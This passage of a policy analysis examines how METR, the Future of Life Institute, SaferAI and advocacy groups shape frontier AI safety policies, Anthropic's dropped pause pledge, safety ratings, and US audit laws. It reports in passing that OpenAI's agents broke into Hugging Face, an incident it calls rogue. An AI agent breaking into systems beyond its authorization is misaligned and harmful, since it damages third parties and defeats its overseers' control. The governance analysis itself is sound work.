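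METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the published documents, lists six of the remaining signatories as having no safety framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing practices but did not include a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published one for AI that runs on its devices.

METR says listing a policy doesn't mean endorsing it. The comparison helps companies and legislators see what others have promised and makes a missing policy easy to spot. Checking whether a company keeps its promises takes different work, such as METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports.

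### How much of this METR caused

Anthropic has acknowledged METR's influence on its first policy. When it announced the policy in 2023, Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for its expertise, particularly on tests for autonomous capabilities, and credited it with originating the framework "which inspired our approach". This is good evidence because it comes from the people who made the decision, at the time they made it.

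The evidence that METR influenced other companies' policies is weaker. Anthropic says that its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar ones. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund on the website of the research organisation GovAI, also says that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. Neither account says that METR advised OpenAI or Google DeepMind on their policies. If METR influenced them, it may have done so mainly through Anthropic's example.

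The Seoul commitments, a public promise made at an international summit, gave companies another reason to publish. METR's idea may have helped shape that promise. METR's 2023 page cites a speech on responsible scaling by Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, and a press release on the subject from a California state senator. Politicians were therefore discussing the idea, but these sources don't show who wrote it into the commitments. More recently, laws in California, New York and the European Union have begun to require such documents from some developers.

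METR says it introduced the concept in 2023, and Anthropic's acknowledgement supports this. Anthropic's example and governments probably contributed at least as much as METR did to the concept's spread to twelve companies.

### Anthropic drops the pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy, which dropped the commitment central to METR's design. In earlier versions, Anthropic had publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute said the pledge meant that if Anthropic believed its tools had outstripped its ability to control them, "they would stop building them".

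Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its Level 3 protections either way, but security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing the weights is now a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic also promised to publish risk reports every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals and will be used to grade its own progress. It describes these goals as public but not binding.

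Anthropic gives three reasons: the thresholds were too ambiguous to persuade anyone else to act, the political climate had turned against regulation, and the safeguards for the highest levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. For the third, it cites a report in which the research organisation RAND describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

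These reasons stem from a worry that if Anthropic paused and others didn't, it would fall behind and less careful companies would lead. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that Anthropic didn't feel unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Issuepedia's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026). Williams and Freund report that the company also argued that the old policy gave it an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause.

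Some commentators looked for a different cause. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* reports that the change followed a pressure campaign by the Pentagon, which was in dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models. Anthropic's published explanation doesn't mention the dispute, and the timing alone doesn't show that it affected the policy.

The pause had always allowed exceptions. METR's 2023 proposal let a developer continue scaling if its rivals' scaling posed an unacceptable risk and the developer had exhausted other ways of preventing that risk, including intensive advocacy for regulation. The developer would have to tell its staff, board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic's first policy had a narrower exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor being close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version,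 in October 2024, extended the exception to cover any competitor about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

Under its old policy, Anthropic started with demanding safeguards and could lower them if competitors did less. Under version 3.0, it starts with weaker safeguards and will adopt the demanding ones if competitors do too or if it has a clear lead. Holden Karnofsky, whom METR had thanked in 2023 for helping to frame its proposal, led the rewrite.

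### Reactions to version 3.0

METR's reaction was mixed. Chris Painter, then its policy director, had reviewed an early draft. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) quotes him telling TIME that Anthropic "believes it needs to shift into triage mode" because methods of assessing and reducing risk weren't keeping pace with capabilities. Painter liked the emphasis on risk reports and publicly verifiable roadmaps, but he feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which the danger grows gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm.

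Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, mainly because it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model whose risks are unacceptable. Breaking a promise to pause would have attracted public scrutiny, and actually pausing would have been a credible warning to everyone else. A risk report that admits a high risk and then justifies the release will get much less attention. They also worried that other companies would use the update as an excuse to weaken their own policies without becoming more transparent.

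They became more positive on closer reading. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they thought it better for a company to admit this than to leave in place a promise it wouldn't honour. They also noted that Anthropic hadn't lowered any existing protection and had promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguards where the costs were comparable.

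Their defence is convincing on honesty but less so on accountability, because Anthropic now sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. The policy requires outside review of a risk report only when a model is extremely capable and the public version is heavily redacted. Anthropic said in February that its current models didn't yet require such a review, so METR's critical reviews that spring were pilots the company chose to allow.

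Williams and Freund also point out that if competition is the real problem, Anthropic should, by its own logic, push harder for regulation. METR had made intensive advocacy a condition of going ahead without a pause.

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions of the policy between 2 April and 8 July. In its original design, METR called for safeguards against rushed or opaque revisions, and a public changelog helps prevent opaque ones. Anyone who wants to hold Anthropic to its policy still has to check which version was in force at the time.

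### How the Future of Life Institute grades companies

The Future of Life Institute publishes its *AI Safety Index* about twice a year. In a short summary, the institute says it wants the comparison to create "reputational pressure" on companies. The latest edition, from July 2026, covers nine companies and has 37 indicators in six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | Examples of what they cover | Best grade |
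|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing, rewards for finding flaws | C+ (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind) |
| Current Harms | 9 | Benchmark scores, privacy, serious incidents, military use | B- (Anthropic) |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | How the published policy identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk | B- (Anthropic) |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling far more capable systems | D+ (Anthropic, OpenAI) |
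| Governance and Accountability | 4 | Legal structure, protection for whistleblowers | B (Anthropic) |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Published instructions to models, voluntary commitments, stance on safety laws | B+ (Anthropic) |

The institute's staff collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) answered it. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI didn't.

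Seven experts then graded the companies in the domains that matched their expertise. Four are academics who work on AI: Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Sharon Li and Tegan Maharaj. The others are Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford; Yi Zeng, who heads a safety institute in Beijing; and Sneha Revanur of Encode. They graded against absolute standards, so every company could have received an A. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain grades to get an overall score.

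The panel's criticisms are more informative than its letter grades. It found that no company had put the flagship model under review through a human uplift trial, a controlled experiment on how much a model helps people cause harm. It also found almost no genuinely independent review of companies' safety tests. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint". That is harsh because METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, although those reviews weren't audits.

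OpenAI led in Risk Assessment, where the institute credited it with a broader set of evaluations and diverse outside testing. About a week after the index came out, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The institute had already identified a related weakness from OpenAI's disclosure that outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. It had advised the company to assess the risks of internal use beforehand.

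The institute also admits that it can't verify companies' claims, so it must assume their official reports are true. It can't assess how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose this. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns business customers that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model performs.

### SaferAI's method

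SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates only the published safety policies. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) applies SaferAI's method to twelve developers' policies, using 65 weighted criteria. On SaferAI's scale, 0% means the policy doesn't mention a principle and 100% means the company has implemented it in an exemplary way, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025).

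The median score was about 18%, but a company that combined the best existing practices of all its peers would score 54%. The commitments were often too vague for a reader to predict what a company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept them. According to the study, low scores may be natural in a field much younger than other industries that manage serious risks.

The choice of method can change the ranking. SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both published ratings on 17 July 2025. SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, at 22% to 20%, while the institute scored Google DeepMind at 1.76 and Meta at 1.06. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, said that Google DeepMind did some good safety research but made few solid commitments in its policies. The institute's panel could give credit for that research, which a rating based only on policies leaves out.

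The two methods aren't fully independent, since the institute uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence for the Safety Frameworks domain. But readers can trace a SaferAI score back to individual criteria with known weights. They can't do this with the institute's grades, because each panellist decides how much weight to give each indicator and the individual grades are confidential.

### Objections to the grades and the graders

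The institute's overall score weights each domain equally, so Anthropic's B+ for sharing information counts as much as its D+ for existential safety. Someone who cares mainly about losing control of AI would see little difference between Anthropic and OpenAI, which both got a D+ for existential safety. Equal weighting is a defensible choice, but it helps determine which company ranks first.

Letter grades also exaggerate small differences. OpenAI's score fell from 2.31 in December 2025 to 2.28 in July 2026, just below the boundary between C+ and C. The full report lists OpenAI's grade as C in the table and C+ in the text.

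Some indicators test agreement with the institute more than safety. Companies get credit for answering the institute's survey. If a panellist weighted all ten Information Sharing indicators equally, this could add at most about 0.07 to the overall score, a small amount but more than OpenAI lost. Answering can also help in other domains, because it lets a company describe policies it hasn't published. Another indicator is whether the company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and controllably. A company could reject that demand and still test its models carefully.

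Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several panellists share the concerns about catastrophic risk that the institute campaigns on. Revanur's position is a more specific problem because her group, Encode, lobbies for AI laws, and one indicator covers how companies respond to them. The institute says it chose panellists without conflicts of interest, but it doesn't publish who gave which grade, so outsiders can't check whether Encode's campaigns affected a result.

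SaferAI's founder may also have started out as a critic of the policies that SaferAI rates. *Responsible Scaling Policies* (elifland, 2023), a list of early posts on LessWrong, includes "Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong" by the user simeon_c, who is apparently Campos. Such an opinion is a good reason to prefer ratings whose criteria and evidence readers can inspect, though it doesn't make a rating wrong.

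### A complaint against Mistral

Mistral, a French company, came last in the 2026 index with a score of 0.33. The institute complained that the company had no published safety framework and that its leaders consistently played down the risks of frontier AI. METR had already listed Mistral among the companies that signed the Seoul commitments but had no framework, so the first complaint is easy to check.

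Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models. Mistral publishes its models' weights, so customers can decide how to adapt them and which safety controls to add. It also said it was risky for a handful of companies to decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone else.

Mistral has a point about some of the indicators. One measures whether a company stops customers from removing safeguards by further training, which is very hard once anyone can download the weights. But a company that publishes its weights can also publish a plan for severe risks, as Mistral had agreed to do. When the institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026, two years after the summit, Mistral still hadn't produced one, despite the Seoul pledge and METR's list. Neither METR nor the institute can impose a penalty.

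### Whether a poor grade changes what a company does

Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the index was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at companies. His evidence was that more than half of them now answer the survey. Participation rose from three of seven companies in July 2025 (Future of Life Institute, 2025) to five of eight that December (Fortune, 2025). In 2026, five of nine answered, and xAI, which had answered every earlier survey, did not.

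Answering a survey shows that a company cares about its grade, not that it has made its models safer, and the scores give little sign of steady improvement. The table combines the 2026 scores with those from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2025) and its December edition.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 (C+) |
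| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 (D-) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.98 | 0.87 (D-) |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.33 (F) |

Small changes in these scores mean little. The institute added indicators on serious incidents and military use in 2026, and a new expert joined the panel. DeepSeek's score nearly tripled and then fell by more than half within a year. These swings probably reflect changes in both the company's conduct and how the institute and its panel judged it.

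Meta is the best example of a company that improved after a poor grade. It rose from sixth place to fourth, ran more internal and outside evaluations, and published a more detailed safety framework. But the panel linked Meta's new attitude to a change of leadership, and the institute observed that several companies, including Meta, were updating their frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. The change of leadership or the deadlines could explain the improvement without the index.

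However, the panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause, which it cared about most. One reviewer thought that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". Russell complained in a statement from the Future of Life Institute that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The institute asked Anthropic to restore its pledge. Anthropic had dropped it after topping the index in both 2025 editions, and five months later it came first again with almost the same score.

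## How advocacy groups and evaluators influence American law

A government can fine a company for breaking a safety commitment, which an evaluator or a ratings group cannot do. Since 2024, advocacy groups have tried to get American legislators to turn companies' voluntary promises into legal duties, including a duty to allow outside checks. They have had more success with requirements to publish safety plans than with requirements for outside checks. Two laws on AI auditing that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed in September 2026 set rules for auditors but do not require any developer to hire one.

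### The tools that groups use

Advocacy groups can influence a law most directly by proposing it. In California, the legislator who introduces a bill is called its author, and an outside group that brings the idea, often with draft wording, is called its sponsor. Legislative staff record the sponsor's name. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), a staff analysis for senators, lists Fathom as the source of one of the two laws that Newsom signed. Fathom is a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI systems.

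Testifying lets a group answer legislators' questions in public. According to METR, Chris Painter's written testimony to the Senate on 30 September covered the Hugging Face break-in, patterns in the risks from AI agents across the industry, and ways to anticipate the next incident. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo Research's chief executive, also testified to the Senate that autumn. BABL AI, which audits AI systems commercially, says its founder, Shea Brown, spoke at a committee hearing in 2025 in favour of a California register of AI auditors. Brown knows how auditing works, but a register could also help an established firm stand out from its competitors.

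Written comments are a less visible form of influence. A federal agency publishes a draft rule or guidance, and anyone may suggest changes. METR submitted comments at least five times between June 2023 and March 2025. In 2024, for example, it asked the US AI Safety Institute to say more about elicitation and robust safeguards in its draft guidance on misuse. A month later, it suggested changes on red-teaming and security to a Commerce Department rule that would have required developers to report on their most advanced models.

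Evaluators can say something useful about these technical questions. But an agency can ignore their comments, and a new president can abandon the policy. In January 2025, Donald Trump revoked the executive order that had led to the reporting rule.

Letters show legislators and officials how broad a group's support is. On 9 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations wrote to Trump about the government's new voluntary, unpublished framework for reviewing frontier models before their wider release. The signatories accepted that parts of the framework might have to stay secret, but wanted to see its standards, structure and operational details. They argued that sharing it only with the largest companies disadvantaged smaller developers and could help the large companies shape the rules in their favour.

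The signatories included Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for smaller government, and the left-leaning Center for American Progress, which makes the letter harder to dismiss as the view of one political camp. Omidyar Network (2026), a funder, wrote in its own name in June to support both of California's auditing bills.

Some groups supply advice or people. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit, has placed fellows with technology expertise in congressional offices and federal agencies. Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators on 16 September with the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra of METR, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. Outsiders can't easily trace what such advice changes, because nobody publishes the drafts from before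 and after a conversation.

METR and Apollo mostly use testimony, comments and advice, and leave sponsorship and coalition letters to campaigners. Neither signed the September letter, and neither appears on the list of SB 813's supporters that a California Assembly committee compiled in July, although the bill would have set standards for organisations like them. They have a practical reason for caution, since an evaluator that campaigns against a developer may find it harder to get access to its models. Encode, which has no such access, doesn't face this risk. As a result, the people who know most about how outside assessments go wrong are often missing from the public record when legislators decide what an audit must include.

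### California's first attempts to require audits

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in 2024. Its sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode. The bill would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. From 2026, developers of these models would have had to hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance with the law. They would also have had to publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

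OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then told Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the most expensive models without considering whether people were using them in risky settings. He also set up an expert panel to advise the state, and the panel became important to the later bills.

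Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which Encode also co-sponsored. An earlier version of the bill would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to assess whether they were following their own safety protocols, according to *SB 813* (2026), a staff analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The auditor would have had access to any material reasonably necessary for the assessment, and the results would have gone to the state's Attorney General.

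SB 53 no longer contained that clause when Newsom signed it in September 2025. The law requires major developers to disclose their safety protocols and protects whistleblowers, as Nolan (2025) explains in *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*. Large developers must also describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and, when they release a new frontier model, report how far outside evaluators were involved. The law sets no minimum for outside assessment, so a developer could probably comply by briefly describing very little of it. The state therefore depends heavily on what companies and whistleblowers tell it.

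Like SB 53, two other bills lost clauses requiring regular independent audits: SB 243, a bill on companion chatbots that became law in 2025, and SB 503, a bill on bias in health-care AI that was still before the Assembly in July 2026. The committee thought the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for deciding who may conduct an audit, what standards apply and how to ensure the auditor's independence. Its evidence was a letter in which four business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade association TechNet, called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent".

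This objection has some force, because an audit by an unqualified firm could reassure people without good reason. But the objection can also delay audits indefinitely, since few firms will train auditors until audits are required. The business groups raised it in a letter opposing AB 1405, a bill to register auditors and set rules for their conduct. They may have thought the bill's standards were too weak, but the bill was an attempt to fix the problem they described.

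### What happened to SB 813

Under Fathom's original proposal for SB 813, a developer could have its model certified by a private organisation that the Attorney General had approved. If someone later sued the developer over an injury or damage to property, the court would presume that the developer had taken reasonable care, and the person suing would have to prove otherwise. The successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that legislators removed this presumption and later other important parts of the bill.

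The presumption would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but it would also have made it harder for injured people to win in court. This is likely one reason the Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent such people, were opposed. The January 2026 version no longer included the presumption, and it gave a new state commission on AI standards the job of approving the private organisations, now called independent verification organisations (IVOs).

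Without the presumption, companies had much less to gain from the scheme. That month, TechNet complained that it "lacks clear incentives". The bill's opponents at the time included industry groups, such as the California Chamber of Commerce, and civil liberties and consumer groups, such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation.

By June, the bill provided for a seven-member commission that would write two kinds of standard: a minimum for complying with state law, and another to recognise systems that went substantially further. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, liked this because a standing body could update technical standards without waiting for a new law.

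The Chamber of Commerce replied that no seven people could know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other field where people use AI. It also asked whether the commission would have to follow the state's normal rulemaking procedure, with public comment and court review. In response, the committee suggested more staff or specialised working groups.

Legislators then removed the commission too. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the law as Newsom signed it on 9 September. By January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must decide how organisations can apply to become IVOs, which criteria they must meet, and when they can lose their status. An IVO may take payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result. It must report each year on its methods and on any funding changes that could affect its independence.

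The law states that no developer has to use an IVO. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an auditor's check of the system is relevant but doesn't settle the case. This is all that remains of the legal protection Fathom proposed, and it may not be enough to persuade a developer to pay for a thorough assessment.

The law gives evaluators another chance to influence the rules. The agency must set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and it must report the groups' findings to the legislature. An evaluator that wants strong rules on access, for instance, can argue for them in these groups without joining a campaign.

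### What AB 1405 requires of auditors

AB 1405, which Newsom signed on the same day, regulates the people who conduct audits. Its author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, had no outside sponsor. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* lists Oakland Privacy and Transparency Coalition.ai as its supporters in 2025 and industry associations as its opponents.

From January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the state. The law defines this as a check of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor who checked whether a developer had the controls that SB 53 requires would probably need to register. METR's measurements of what models can do probably fall outside the definition, because they don't assess compliance.

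AB 1405 requires a registered auditor to give the audited company a report on the results, any deficiencies and possible remedies. The report must also describe the audit's limits, including important gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. METR has made similar disclosures in its own reviews, where readers can see them, but AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish the auditor's report.

Legislators weakened the rules before passing them. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so they could accept one as soon as the audit ends. The rules also start two years later than first planned, and licensed accountants can follow their own profession's independence rules instead.

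The register still adds oversight that AI auditing lacked. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct to the state, which can remove the auditor from the register or refer the case to the Attorney General. Auditing firms can't stop their employees from reporting them. These measures only help if audits take place, which will depend on other laws or on companies volunteering. In July, two bills that would require yearly audits of companion chatbots were still moving through the legislature.

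### Illinois requires an audit

The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in spring 2026, and Governor JB Pritzker indicated he intended to sign it. The bill resembles SB 53 but requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year.

The auditor gets access to all material reasonably necessary for the audit. In its report, the auditor must explain whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, where and why the developer has departed from it, and how good the developer's internal controls are. The report must also list the people who worked on the audit, their conflicts of interest, and the information they examined. State officials can see the report, and the developer must publish a high-level summary.

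New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is closer to SB 53. The initial proposal also included a third-party audit, but the final law relies on published safety plans and reports of serious incidents.

| Measure | Outcome | Duty to use an outside assessor | Who sees the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Vetoed in September 2024 | Yearly audit of compliance with the law | The public, in redacted form |
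| SB 53, earlier version | Clause dropped in 2025 | Yearly audit of compliance with the developer's own protocol | The Attorney General |
| SB 53, California | Signed in September 2025 | None, but large developers must disclose how they use third parties | The public sees the developer's own account |
| RAISE Act, New York | Signed in December 2025 | None | The public sees the developer's safety plan |
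| SB 315, Illinois | Passed by the legislature in spring 2026 | Yearly audit of compliance with the law | State officials; the public sees a summary |
| SB 813, California | Signed in September 2026 | None; companies may choose to use an IVO | No duty to publish an assessment |
| AB 1405, California | Signed in September 2026 | None; auditors must register from 2029 | The audited company |

SB 315 requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but few may exist for frontier AI. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Shea Brown of BABL AI says that no hard standards define sufficient testing. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN says that people use "AI audit" for very different jobs, such as checking a company's governance or testing a system for bias. Fathom was promoting a law to address this problem, and its interviewees would benefit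 from one, but their description fits the varied assessments that AI developers have allowed so far.

Illinois requires audits even though the standards for them aren't ready, while California is preparing standards but doesn't require audits. Some early audits in Illinois will probably be poor, but auditors can learn from doing them and regulators can criticise the results. California could end up with a careful list of qualified organisations that few developers use.

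A developer can also pass a compliance audit with a weak safety plan, as long as the plan meets the law's requirements and the developer follows it. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports address the more important question of whether the company's evidence justifies its conclusion about risk.

### Congress and the White House

Some federal proposals would go further. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would make large frontier developers hire a licensed IVO twice a year to check compliance and assess whether their safety frameworks, governance and risk monitoring were adequate. Developers would have to provide unredacted documents and access to staff and records, which is much more access than some evaluators have been able to negotiate.

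A federal centre would license the IVOs, set rules on their conflicts of interest and receive their findings. It could refer a case to the Attorney General or revoke an IVO's licence. An IVO would then answer to a public authority as well as to the company that gave it access.

The Hugging Face break-in led to more proposals. The bipartisan House bill on independent security audits came days after OpenAI disclosed the incident. The bill would also create a post at the Department of Commerce to oversee AI security, and a separate Kill Switch Act would let federal authorities halt AI models, according to *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Public Citizen's open letter, *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident*, called for an immediate congressional investigation.

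In September, Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar was negotiating an AI safety bill with Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that people familiar with the talks considered it the only realistic chance of passing such a law before the November elections. Other lawmakers wanted stronger measures. According to Semafor, Sanders planned a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development, while Representative Ro Khanna proposed certifying new models, imposing criminal penalties on companies and creating a new federal agency.

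Some supporters of AI testing do not want non-profits to lead it. After the break-in, Senator Maria Cantwell used a hearing to explore the need for a strong federal testing system, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. A public agency could have legal powers that METR lacks, but its work would depend more on who was in office.

The White House has preferred voluntary arrangements. Trump's June 2026 executive order created the review framework that the coalition criticised in its letter. Five Democratic senators had already objected in August to the framework's "opaque standards" for judging a model's risk to national security, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026). Without seeing the standards, advocates and senators can't tell whether a review is rigorous or whether officials treat companies equally.

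In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reports that the administration favoured letting the industry police itself. A White House official told her that companies worried about their models had every right and ability to slow them down. Some officials and AI executives also thought the existing evaluators were too close to the leading companies. This is awkward for METR because it looks like an insider due to the same access and expertise that make its findings useful.

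The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed at the end of September. Its voluntary pledge on independent auditors and evaluators gives METR and similar groups an official endorsement of outside assessment that they can cite in negotiations, but no legal right to see anything. SaferAI's executive director, Henry Papadatos, had told Curi that the companies' earlier voluntary steps were good but rested only on "their goodwill", as the accord does.

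### Companies as opponents and allies

Industry groups object to state AI laws partly because companies would face different rules in different states. TechNet warned that California's verification proposal could conflict with those in Ohio and Connecticut. That would burden companies, especially if two states demanded incompatible tests. A single federal law would solve the problem, but opponents of state laws have also tried to remove them before Congress has agreed on a replacement. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

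The AI industry also spends heavily on elections. In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and others launched Leading the Future, a network of political committees with more than $100 million in initial commitments. It set out to defeat Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress. Anthropic took the other side and gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. A non-profit with a few dozen staff can't match these sums, though a rich company may support the same law for a time.

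The two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, both publicly backed the Illinois bill. Anthropic also endorsed SB 53 shortly before it passed, and in September 2026 OpenAI was lobbying Congress for a national framework.

In 2024, Anthropic expected outside testing to become a legal requirement but thought it was too early to know what the tests should involve. By June 2026, its CEO, Dario Amodei, wanted mandatory tests by a qualified third party for risks in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. He argued that the government should be able to block the release of a model that failed, as it can with an unsafe aircraft.

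Such support makes a law easier to pass and lets developers influence what it contains. Anthropic already publishes risk reports and has outsiders review them, so a law requiring both would burden it less than a competitor that does neither. This is a reason to look closely at the proposal's details, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

In 2025, while defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk over its plan to restructure as a more conventional business, OpenAI sent subpoenas to at least seven non-profits that had criticised it, including Encode and the Future of Life Institute. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said that a sheriff's deputy delivered one to his home and that OpenAI demanded his private messages about SB 53, including those to legislators.

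OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's case, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the groups and whether Musk was involved. He also said OpenAI hadn't opposed SB 53. Encode said it had no funding from Musk.

OpenAI's questions about Musk's money were reasonable in a lawsuit he had brought, but it is much harder to see why the company needed a campaigner's messages to legislators about a safety bill. Whatever OpenAI intended, a small charity has to pay a lawyer to answer a subpoena, and legislators may speak less freely to a group if a company could later read their messages.

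### Did a group cause a clause?

Groups like to claim credit for laws, and legislators like to thank their supporters, so such claims and thanks are not enough to show influence. The best evidence is a dated request for specific wording, followed by a new draft that contains it and a statement by the bill's author or legislative staff that the request was the reason. It also helps to know whether anyone more powerful wanted the same change. The wording must also still be in the bill when it becomes law for the group to have influenced the law itself.

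In June 2026, SB 813 would have had the governor appoint five of the commission's seven members. Encode said it would support the bill if the legislature could appoint a meaningful share of the members, so that no branch of government had undue influence. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes this request and records that the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to a change "in response to this concern". The amended draft let the Speaker of the Assembly appoint the civil society member and the Senate Rules Committee appoint the workers' representative.

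Few cases show more clearly that an advocacy group changed a bill. Legislators may have accepted Encode's amendment so readily because it gave them more power. But they later abolished the commission, so the amendment has no effect on the law, and anyone who looked only at the July draft would greatly overestimate Encode's influence.

Fathom's influence lasted longer. The official record lists Fathom as the bill's source, and the law keeps Fathom's idea of state-approved private verifiers, but not the legal protection or certification system it wanted.

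*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, credits the governor's expert panel, presenting the law as carrying out one of its main recommendations. The panel published its final report in June 2025, two months after the bill passed its first Senate committee, so the report can't have been the origin of the bill. It may well have helped persuade Newsom to sign, since he had appointed the panel.

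METR's influence is harder to establish because it is not on the lists of sponsors and supporters. The best clue is the framework for federal regulation that Anthropic published in June 2026. Anthropic proposed that an outside evaluator read a developer's unredacted risk report, question the company, and publish a review of the evidence, the redactions and any disagreement about the level of risk. METR had already done this for Anthropic in three published reviews. Anthropic probably based the proposal at least partly on those reviews, though Congress would still have to adopt it.

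## European rules and technical standards

The European Union put outside evaluation into its guidance for the most advanced models while American legislators were taking audit requirements out of their bills. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. It leaves many practical details to a voluntary Code of Practice. The Code is a stopgap until European technical standards are ready, in August 2027 or later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*.

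### Who wrote the Code of Practice

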